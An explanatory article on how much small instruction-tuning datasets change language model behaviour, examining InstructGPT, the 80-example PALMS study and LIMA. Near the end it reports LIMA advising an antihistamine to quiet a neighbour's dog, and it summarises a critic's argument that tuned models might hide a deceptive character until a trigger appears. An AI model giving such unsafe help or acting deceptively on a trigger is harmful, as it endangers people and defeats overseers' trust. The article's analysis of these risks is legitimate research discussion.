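# Whether instruction-tuning data shifts model behaviour more than its volume suggests

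## What instruction tuning is and how its volume is counted

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of general text, then trains it further on a far smaller set of instructions, each paired with the kind of response the developer wants. The smaller set tends to change the model's behaviour more than its size seems to warrant. A model that used to continue whatever text it received now answers questions, keeps to a recognisable tone and refuses some requests. Whether the effect is disproportionate depends on how one counts the size of the dataset and which changes in behaviour one considers.

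### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which the model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the largest of Meta AI's LLaMA models, with 65 billion adjustable weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Two thirds of that text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a second filtered web collection, program code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The run took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

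A base model treats a question as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of the base model GPT-3, shows how further training changes this. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by ones about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the request were on a random webpage. If that page were a list of classroom exercises, another exercise would be a sensible guess. *Instruction Following without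 Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a pretrained model that largely generates more questions or formatting symbols.

InstructGPT's behaviour comes from more than one kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors first wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting model. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards outputs that the second scored highly. The moon-landing comparison therefore shows the effect of post-training as a whole, meaning all training after pretraining. In the strict sense, "instruction tuning" means supervised fine-tuning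 on instructions and responses.

Its objective fits on one line. Write x for the instruction and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the wanted response. The training procedure adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

Loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a response token once it has the instruction and the earlier response tokens. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2 the loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Raise all three probabilities to 1/2 and the loss falls to 3.

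Pretraining lowers the same sum over every token of a document. In standard instruction tuning, the instruction serves only as context, and the model is not trained to predict it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe this standard form in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* and note that the input may also contain template tokens, which mark where the user's and the assistant's text begin. They tested a variant that adds the instruction's tokens to the loss but not the template tokens. The variant helped most where instructions were long and responses short, or where there were few examples. They attribute the gain to less overfitting, meaning less memorising of the particular training responses. Researchers have not settled which tokens should count, and Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) complain in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*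 that the choice of loss has had little attention.

### The claim and the prediction behind it

The claim at issue is that instruction data, though a small share of all the data a model trains on, changes the model's behaviour more than that share predicts.

"Predicts" needs a prediction, and the plainest one is that influence is proportional to share. Let r be how often a model does something, such as follow a question with an answer. Let the behaviour occur at rate r₁ in the pretraining text and r₂ in the tuning data, and let s be the tuning data's share of the whole. Then

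r = (1 − s) · r₁ + s · r₂.

If s is one in a million, the tuning data can move r by at most one part in a million, which nobody would notice. This limit is somewhat plausible because the loss formula gives a token no extra weight for coming from an instruction dataset.

OpenAI made a similar argument when it announced InstructGPT, but only about abilities. It wrote that the training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do and has limited power to teach new capabilities, because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. If a share under 2% limits what a model can learn to do, it is not obvious why it does not also limit how the model acts. OpenAI's explanation is that the training unlocks what the model could already do, but this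 is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

The proportional prediction also leaves out the order of training. It assumes the two datasets are shuffled together, whereas instruction tuning normally comes last, when the model is training only on the tuning data. Order matters because later training can undo earlier training. According to *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, changes from narrow fine-tuning are often fragile and further training easily reverses them; mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data is a known remedy, but why the proportion in that mix affects forgetting remains "poorly understood". The experiments used a model of only 70 million weights, but they are still a reason to treat the formula above as a baseline rather than a law of training.

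### Four measures of volume

The share s has no single value, because volume can mean a number of examples, of tokens, of training updates or of bits.

The most common way to measure the volume of instruction-tuning data is to count examples, but this is also the crudest, and it doesn't measure how well the examples match what users ask for. Ouyang and colleagues compared their supervised model, trained on 13,000 prompts, with versions of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors rated both of the larger-dataset models slightly below the smaller-dataset one. The comparison somewhat favoured the smaller dataset because its prompts came largely from the same source as the test prompts. The team gave a similar explanation for the result. Classification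 and question answering, which suit automatic grading, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Counting tokens allows a comparison with pretraining, which has no "examples" in the same sense. It also accounts for differences in length. In the *LIMA* training set (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), how-to articles average about 1,800 tokens, while responses from a set of standard language tasks average 92. The whole set has 1,000 examples and roughly 750,000 tokens. *LIMA* used it to train LLaMA 65B, which had been pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 million for every token in the set.

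Developers usually go through a tuning set several times, however, and each full pass is an epoch. Touvron and colleagues used most of their pretraining text once. Over fifteen epochs, the length of the LIMA run, 750,000 tokens become 11.25 million, or about one in 124,000. (The team did not in fact keep the end state. They picked a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs, which gives a figure between one in 373,000 and one in 187,000.)

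Multiplying examples by epochs gives the number of times the model trains on an example. Dividing that by the batch size, the number of examples processed together, gives the number of updates to the weights. Counting updates greatly narrows the gap between pretraining and tuning. LLaMA's pretraining used batches of 4 million tokens, so 1.4 trillion tokens took about 350,000 updates. The tuning used batches of 32 examples, or roughly 24,000 tokens, so fifteen epochs took about 470 updates.

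| What one counts | Pretraining, LLaMA 65B | Tuning set | Tuning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, each once | 1.4 trillion | 750,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Tokens times epochs (15) | about 1.4 trillion | 11.25 million | 1 in 124,000 |
| Updates to the weights (15 epochs) | about 350,000 | about 470 | 1 in 750 |

Updates also differ in size. The learning rate, which scales each step, peaked at 0.00015 in pretraining and began at 0.00001 in tuning. Weighting every update by its learning rate gives a ratio of about one in 11,000. The ratio for the same training run can therefore vary by a factor of two thousand depending on the unit. The proportional prediction fails with all of these units, though. Even one in 750 allows a shift of little more than a tenth of a percentage point, which would not turn a model that lists further questions into one that answers them.

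Repeated passes over the same data change a model's behaviour without adding new text. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning ran for 16 epochs, and the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first, so by the usual standard the model was overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that people still preferred the outputs of models trained for longer. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's predictive score on held-out text did not track the quality of its writing, and chose which version to use by hand.

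Volume can be measured in bits of information. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to specify, and a token at 1/1024 takes ten, so the loss in base 2 is a count of bits. A response that the base model would nearly have produced anyway carries little information, even if it is long. Two recent works build measures on this idea. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that achieves a given performance, and *Bits That Count* uses the predictive information that a model absorbs in fine-tuning.

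All four measures assume that instruction data can be distinguished from other training data, but the boundary has never been sharp. Stack Exchange questions and answers made up 2% of LLaMA's pretraining mix. That is about 28 billion tokens, some 37,000 times the size of the LIMA set. Developers now also deliberately add instruction data before the tuning stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists 1.1 billion tokens from an instruction collection in the last 100 billion tokens of one phase of base-model training. A share computed from the final tuning set alone omits this earlier data.

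### A counting example

To see where the proportional prediction goes wrong, suppose a model predicts purely by counting which words followed which in its training text. This oversimplifies real models, but not wildly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gathers evidence that the frequencies of words and short word sequences affect models' predictions, and suggests that relatively simple heuristics describe much of their behaviour.

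Suppose the pretraining text contains 10,000 questions, and 1,000 of them (10%) are followed by an answer. The others are followed by another question, an advertisement or the end of the page. If a developer adds 1,000 questions that all have answers, there are 2,000 answers to 11,000 questions, and the rate rises to 18%. The formula gives the same result with s equal to 1/11. Fifteen passes over the added examples would raise the rate to 64%. To reach 90% in a single pass, the developer would need to add 80,000 answered questions instead of 1,000.

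If a chat marker, a token that appears nowhere in the pretraining text, comes before each added response, the counting model's data contains 1,000 cases of the marker, all followed by an answer. The model therefore answers 100% of the time when the marker appears. The 10,000 older questions don't affect this rate because none of them contained the marker. Ten added examples would have produced the same rate as a thousand.

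The arithmetic of shares still applies here, but only to data in the same context, and all the data after the marker are tuning data. Real tuning sets have this property to some extent. Zhou and colleagues introduced a new token to close each speaker's turn, to avoid whatever meaning pretraining had attached to the existing end-of-text token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides related evidence. It replaced the phrase "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training text, as a first demonstration that associations in the training data can shape an instruction's effect, apart from its meaning.

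The marker cannot explain the content of the answers. Counts over 1,000 examples are enough to predict that an answer comes next, but not to compose a good answer to a question unlike any of the 1,000, which tuned models often do. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it was code, yet Ouyang and colleagues saw the model summarise code, answer questions about it, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Their observations were informal, and the model had also been through reinforcement learning. They add that GPT-3 could do these tasks too, with more careful prompting. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* distinguishes what a model can do from what it is likely to do. If the ability is already there, a small dataset could plausibly change the likelihood across every topic at once. But that is a claim about how models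 generalise, and the counting example includes no mechanism for it.

### What could shift

"Behaviour" covers several things that may respond to data quite differently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a prompt that has a language model inspect a dataset and predict how training on it would change a model, even on unrelated requests. The prompt's list of possible changes includes persona (the character a model presents), style, vocabulary, default formats, beliefs about facts, and patterns of refusal.

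Most of these fall under format and style or under conduct. Format and style include whether the model answers a prompt or continues it, as well as length, layout and tone. Conduct covers values, refusals and character, such as whether a model declines to help with a crime, flatters its user or admits ignorance. Skill is a separate category, the ability to get a proof or a translation right. Factual claims are hard to classify, because a model that starts to assert something new may have learned a fact or may have taken on a character who would say it.

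InstructGPT changed by different amounts in format, conduct and skill. It kept more often to explicit constraints on format, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues achieved part of that change without training by giving GPT-3 a well-chosen prefix with a few examples, which reduced the rate at which people preferred InstructGPT from 85% to 71%. Conduct improved on some measures. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, against GPT-3's 41%. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Skill, so far as standard benchmarks measure it, fell in places. The reinforcement learning stage reduced accuracy in reading comprehension and in translation from French, and the team recovered much of it by mixing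 pretraining text back in.

Benchmarks can blur these categories because a base model that knows the right answer but replies with another question scores zero. If its score jumps after tuning, the only change may be in the format of its replies. *Bits That Count* argues that the difference matters in practice because a model that already has a dangerous ability and lacks only the right prompt poses a very different risk from a model without the ability.

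## Eighty question-and-answer pairs and GPT-3 (2021)

In 2021, the year before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, two of its researchers tried a much smaller intervention on GPT-3. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with written answers and measured how its replies on sensitive subjects changed. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the dataset at about 120 kilobytes, against 570 gigabytes of pretraining text. That is one part in 4.75 million. (The announcement gives the share as 0.000000211%, but that figure is the plain ratio. As a percentage it is about 0.00002%.)

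### Writing the positions and the answers

Solaiman and Dennison began by writing a position on how the model should behave in each of eight categories: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as a substitute for treatment. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. The researchers drew on US law and international human rights law, and presented the positions as one cultural point of view without claiming they were universal.

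Only ten of the 80 questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted these categories, and they focused on those in which the model had at first performed poorly. The other seventy covered broad topics such as history, science, technology and government policy. One of them asked why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

A professional writer composed the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The researchers outlined what the answers to the ten targeted questions should convey. They gave no outline for the other seventy, but checked those answers and edited them where necessary. The guidelines specified an encyclopedic style, with no first person, anecdotes or contractions. An earlier attempt, in which one of the researchers wrote the samples herself, had gone badly. The tuned model's output was no better than her samples. It also seemed more biased, though the researchers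 did not investigate this.

The count of 80 examples does not measure the human work behind them. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflicts in GPT-3, welcomes the method's heavy human involvement but notes that it requires a good deal of labour, time and money.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs each. With four examples per batch, each model received 40 updates, except the smallest, which used batches of eight and received 20. The LIMA run took about 470 updates. Question tokens counted towards the loss at a tenth of the weight of answer tokens.

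### The control models

Solaiman and Dennison trained a second set of models on 100 snippets from a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, to test whether fine-tuning on any carefully edited text might make a model's output more civil, whatever position the text took. They matched the distribution of snippet lengths to that of the 80 answers and did not select for any stance. If these control models had improved as much as the models trained on the answers, the positions in the answers would have made no difference.

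For the final test, the researchers wrote five questions in each category and had every model answer each question three times, for 120 answers per model. They ran the answers through Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The tuned models had lower average scores than the base models, and the control models fell in between. Tuning on good prose alone therefore reduced toxicity, but by less than tuning on the full set of answers.

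The tuned models' data differed from the control data in both content and format. It presented the chosen positions as questions and answers, while the control snippets were ordinary passages, such as the opening of an encyclopedia entry on astronomy. A control set of neutral questions and answers would have separated the effects of the two. A model trained on only the 70 broad questions would have shown how much the ten targeted ones added. Format is unlikely to explain everything, because in the published examples the base models also answered the test questions, though often badly. Asked how to treat cancer, the largest base model recommended a change of diet and disparaged oncologists, while the tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments.

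### How much the ratings changed

Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The average rating rose in every category for the largest model, which had 175 billion weights.

| Category | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
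| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

Across the eight categories, the mean score rose from 2.88 to 3.92, about a quarter of the scale's range. If the data's effect were proportional to its volume, a share of one in 4.75 million would produce no visible change.

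The changes for sexual activity and terrorism were modest. Solaiman and Dennison report a significant improvement in every category, but each average covers only 15 answers per model, so a rise of 0.21 is weak evidence. A high starting score can't explain the small gain on terrorism, since health started almost as high and rose by 1.36. The sample answers on terrorism suggest partial success. The base model answered yes when asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified. The tuned model answered that there are no moral grounds for them, but then defended some killing of civilians by soldiers.

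The human characteristics category improved most, and some of its training questions were close to the test questions. The training set included "What would make me more likeable?" and the test set "How do I make my classmates like me?" But by the researchers' count, 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, so the model must have generalised to some extent. They speculated that it was extrapolating from pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. The LIMA team later proposed a related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is the claim that tuning mainly selects a format and style for what a model has already learned.

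The ratings measure agreement with the chosen positions, not good conduct in general. A model tuned towards the opposite positions could score equally well if the ratings were based on those positions. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* therefore stresses the values and experience of both the people who write the answers and the people who rate them.

### Larger models, and skills

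The effect grew with the size of the model. Connor Leahy of the open-source research group EleutherAI, who had no part in the work, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI claims to have mitigated bias and toxicity in GPT-3* that he was surprised so small a dataset achieved so much. He took the result as further evidence that large models learn a lot from little input, and added that the method seemed to start working properly only above 6 billion weights.

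Solaiman and Dennison suggested that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed for the same change should fall linearly. Their experiment does not test this, because they trained models of every size on the same 80 examples. The toxicity scores also favour larger models, because their base versions were more toxic to begin with, which left more toxicity to remove.

Tuning barely changed the model's skills. The researchers gave the largest base model and its tuned version 18 standard tests, mostly on arithmetic, with some on trivia, analogies and predicting the end of a passage. On 11 of them, the two scores differed by less than one percentage point. The biggest gap was in adding six-digit numbers, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.6%, while accuracy on quiz questions rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. The tuned model did worse on 11 tests and better on six, so tuning may have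 slightly reduced its overall performance. The researchers left out some other benchmarks for lack of time, but these results fit the distinction between conduct and skill, since 40 updates changed how the model discussed beauty or illness and left its arithmetic roughly unchanged.

### Sixty samples

Before commissioning the dataset, Solaiman and Dennison tested how small it could be. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight model on increasing numbers of question-and-answer samples they had written themselves, then checked whether it punctuated correctly, answered the question, and gave responses about as long as the training answers. These measures mostly stopped improving at around 60 samples, so the pair set the initial target at 70 to leave a margin.

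This early report of saturation in instruction tuning is rough, since it rests on several small experiments on a single model, described in one paragraph. The measures it names cover only the form of the replies, not whether the model opposed violence or declined to diagnose an illness, so the test cannot show that 60 examples are enough to change a model's values. Ten questions were added to target weak categories, which suggests that 70 mostly general answers had not been enough for every subject.

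### Outside the question-and-answer format

The ratings and toxicity scores come from test questions in the same format as the training data. In the one test that used a different format, the researchers had the models complete openings such as "She was very", or the name of a religious group followed by "are", 800 times each, and recorded the most common descriptive word.

The results were mixed. For white people, the largest base model's top word was "Supremacist" and the tuned model's was "Canadians". But new biases also appeared. For Muslims, tuning changed the top word from "Numberless" to "Isil" in the model with 760 million weights, and from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism" in the model with 125 million. The largest tuned model's top word for Muslims was "Heterosexual". A single top word is a noisy measure, so some of these differences may be accidental. Still, tuning changed behaviour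 less consistently here than in answers to questions.

The toxicity scores came from Perspective. VentureBeat noted that researchers had criticised the tool for mishandling statements that quote hate speech to condemn it, and for flagging Black speakers' English as offensive more often than white speakers'. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged such biases and gave them as the reason for also using human raters.

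### InstructGPT: more demonstrations, and rankings

OpenAI cited this experiment as earlier work when it announced InstructGPT in 2022. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used far more data, with 12,725 responses written by contractors, which they called demonstrations. Contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

The examples are somewhat less varied than their count suggests, because the team built several from a single instruction by attaching different sets of worked cases to it. The responses were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers', or roughly 555,000 tokens in total. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so this dataset offers less text to imitate despite having nearly thirteen times as many examples.

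Fine-tuning took little computation compared with pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and training the final InstructGPT model took 60, or 1.6%.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size, so the preference does not mean that it knew more.

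Nor can the 12,725 demonstrations take the credit for that preference, because InstructGPT also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts. Four outputs give six pairs to compare and nine give 36, so the rankings contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team discarded ties. The model that learned to predict these rankings, called the reward model, assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training lowers

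Loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer y₁. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The language model then produced about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 customer prompts, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to increase

r(x, y) − 0.02 · log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)).

Here p is the probability the current model gives the response, and p₀ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The second term penalises drift from the supervised model. If the current model makes a response ten times as likely as the supervised model did, the response's score falls by about 0.05.

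Each demonstration shows one acceptable response, but the rankings used at this stage compare responses that models produced, including poor ones, so training can also discourage particular faults. The team mixed in eight passages of pretraining text for every response at this stage, which is another influence besides the demonstrations. The starting model also differed from the supervised model that the team used for comparison, since it had two epochs of fine-tuning instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

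Ouyang and colleagues tested the supervised model separately, which gives some idea of what demonstrations achieved alone. Contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, the supervised model, and the models with reinforcement learning. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the supervised model's in about 73% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Reinforcement learning and its additional data therefore account for a considerable part of the improvement. The FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 were preferred to the supervised model in only 30% and 27% of comparisons.

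The supervised model produced the least toxic outputs on a set of prompts chosen to test for toxic continuations, but raters also liked its outputs least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate responses.

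## A thousand examples and LLaMA: the LIMA experiment (2023)

Much of InstructGPT's improvement came from reinforcement learning on human rankings, so its results leave open how much demonstrations alone can achieve. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations without any reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model, LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), with the leading chatbots of the time.

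The LIMA experiment tested what its team named the superficial alignment hypothesis. By "alignment" they mean tuning a model to serve its users. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when replying to users. Pretraining text includes sarcastic forum replies and legal notices as well as helpful explanations, and on this view tuning mainly leads the model to write like the helpful explanations. The team inferred that if alignment is largely about style, a developer could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with "a rather small set of examples".

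A good result from a small set would support the hypothesis without proving it, since a small set might also be enough if fine-tuning were a very efficient way to teach new skills. The wording also leaves open how small "rather small" is and how good "sufficiently" is. (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* later proposed a measurable definition.)

### Varied prompts, uniform answers

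The team wanted prompts on many subjects and answers all in the style of a helpful assistant. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites.

| Source | Examples | Approximate share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 17% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 17% |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 48% |
| Reddit, a forum for short fiction and poems | 150 | 6% |
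| Standard language tasks | 50 | 2% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 10% |

For Stack Exchange, the researchers sampled from 174 communities so that the largest did not dominate. They took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each. An automatic filter dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they picked a category first and then an article, and changed openings such as "This article" to "The following answer". They selected the Reddit examples by hand, because the most popular replies there are often jokes.

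In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, the researchers used a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format improved performance. They also included 13 prompts with toxic or malicious content and wrote partial or full refusals in response.

As with the 80 answers used to tune GPT-3, the number of examples doesn't reflect how much human work went into them. Stack Exchange's voters and wikiHow's moderators had sorted a vast amount of text before the team began. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the effort of building such examples, which is hard to scale up.

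The team trained the model for 15 epochs and chose among the checkpoints by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT gave the model's responses higher grades.

### Comparison with the chatbots of April 2023

The main test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. The team admits that this group had significant contact with the researchers who wrote the training prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another system's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better.

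One baseline was Alpaca 65B, the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. The others were commercial systems as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither | Opponent preferred | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
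| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's responses were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures count ties as well as wins, which a critic objected to in the forum post *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment". Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equal to or preferred over LIMA's in 82% of cases.

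The critic estimated the figures in the table's last column by assuming that the strength of raters' preferences follows a bell curve, with ties in a band around zero. Discarding the ties instead would lower LIMA's share against GPT-4 to 24%. One commenter found the critique overstated because GPT-4, as the best model available, was a demanding opponent. That is fair, but the estimates still fit poorly with the team's claim that such simple tuning is "enough to compete with the state of the art".

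The commercial systems also had different base models, so LIMA's loss to GPT-4 and win over DaVinci003 don't show how good its tuning was. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because the base model is the same. Raters preferred LIMA about twice as often, even though Alpaca 65B was tuned on 52 times as many examples. But the two datasets also differ in response length. According to Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, even the 1,000 longest responses in the Alpaca data average less than half the length of LIMA's.

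The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them to anything, and judged half to be excellent and 12% to be failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 45% of the responses were excellent and 20% failed. The samples are small, but LIMA seems to have generalised beyond the kinds of request in its training set.

### More of the same, or something new

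To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets. They sampled five responses to each test prompt and used ChatGPT to grade each one for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Variety also seemed to help. The filtered Stack Exchange set, which has a mixture of questions, produced a better model than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The team acknowledged that the two sources may differ in other ways. wikiHow's answers, for example, are more than three times as long.

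The researchers repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange set, up to sixteen times its initial size, with no measurable change in the grades.

That plateau is limited evidence. It comes from a model with 7 billion weights, while LIMA has 65 billion. ChatGPT's grading instructions cover relevance, clarity, completeness and detail but don't mention accuracy, and their description of the top grade includes headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model could therefore stop improving on this scale once it had learned the layout, even if more examples would still make its answers more accurate. All the added examples also came from the same source and had passed the same filter.

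Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to the training data substantially improved LIMA's performance in conversation. Its original 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one exchange. In ten live conversations, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The team then wrote ten dialogues, adapted twenty more from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

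The test covered only ten conversations, and one early mistake can spoil several later turns. Even so, a fall in the failure rate from 36% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so they plausibly brought out an ability it had learned in pretraining.

An appendix describes a similar effect from six examples. An early version of LIMA often ignored instructions about the structure of an answer. When asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named sections, it wrote a plausible plan but used its own headings. The team added six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with prescribed sections. The retrained model produced all five sections in order, although the training data contained no marketing plans. The team illustrated the improvement with two cases and gave no success rate, so this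 is weaker evidence than the dialogues.

Together, these experiments suggest that an example's effect depends heavily on what the dataset already contains. Adding thousands of forum answers did not improve the grades, while enlarging the dataset by 3% changed how the model handled conversations.

### Rare failures

The preference study measured how good LIMA's responses usually were, but for some purposes the worst responses matter more. The critic in *MetaAI* imagines a chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival but abuses the user 10% of the time. That chatbot could win a preference study and still be the worse product.

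A test of 300 prompts can easily miss rare faults. If a model gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, it would have about a 74% chance of giving none in 300 prompts.

Zhou and colleagues tested safety separately, on 30 sensitive prompts. LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for its use. The team found unsafe responses more likely when the malicious intent was implicit.

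The test used only ten malicious prompts, so the result is compatible with a true rate of safe responses from about 26% to 88%. The team reported no comparison with a model trained without the 13 refusals, so the test doesn't show how much those examples contributed. The critic added that the researchers hadn't given the sensitive prompts to the other chatbots and had chosen most of the test prompts themselves, which means the test reveals little about whether someone else could get unsafe responses from the model.

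The critic also offered a theoretical argument and called it an idiosyncratic opinion. A base model has learned from harmful and deceptive writers as well as honest ones. A small set of good answers could equally come from an honest character or from a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears. Supervised fine-tuning therefore can't rule out the deceptive character, but reinforcement learning might, because it doesn't train the model purely to predict text.

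A commenter on *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* replied that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad responses. The critic conceded that "sufficiently" was undefined and that 80% safe responses might meet the team's standard. Another commenter noted that "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of responses are good, which would be alarming in a system where a single bad response could be catastrophic, or it could mean 99.7% confidence that the system will never fail, whatever anyone asks it.

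LIMA's 1,000 examples changed the model's usual behaviour, so the objection does little to weaken the claim that a set this small can do so. It is a much stronger argument against relying on such a set for all of a public chatbot's safety training.

### Benchmarks and judges

The critic also complained that the team had run no standard benchmarks. Commenters pointed out that tests such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, measure capabilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve. One argued that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which can contain errors or leak into training data.

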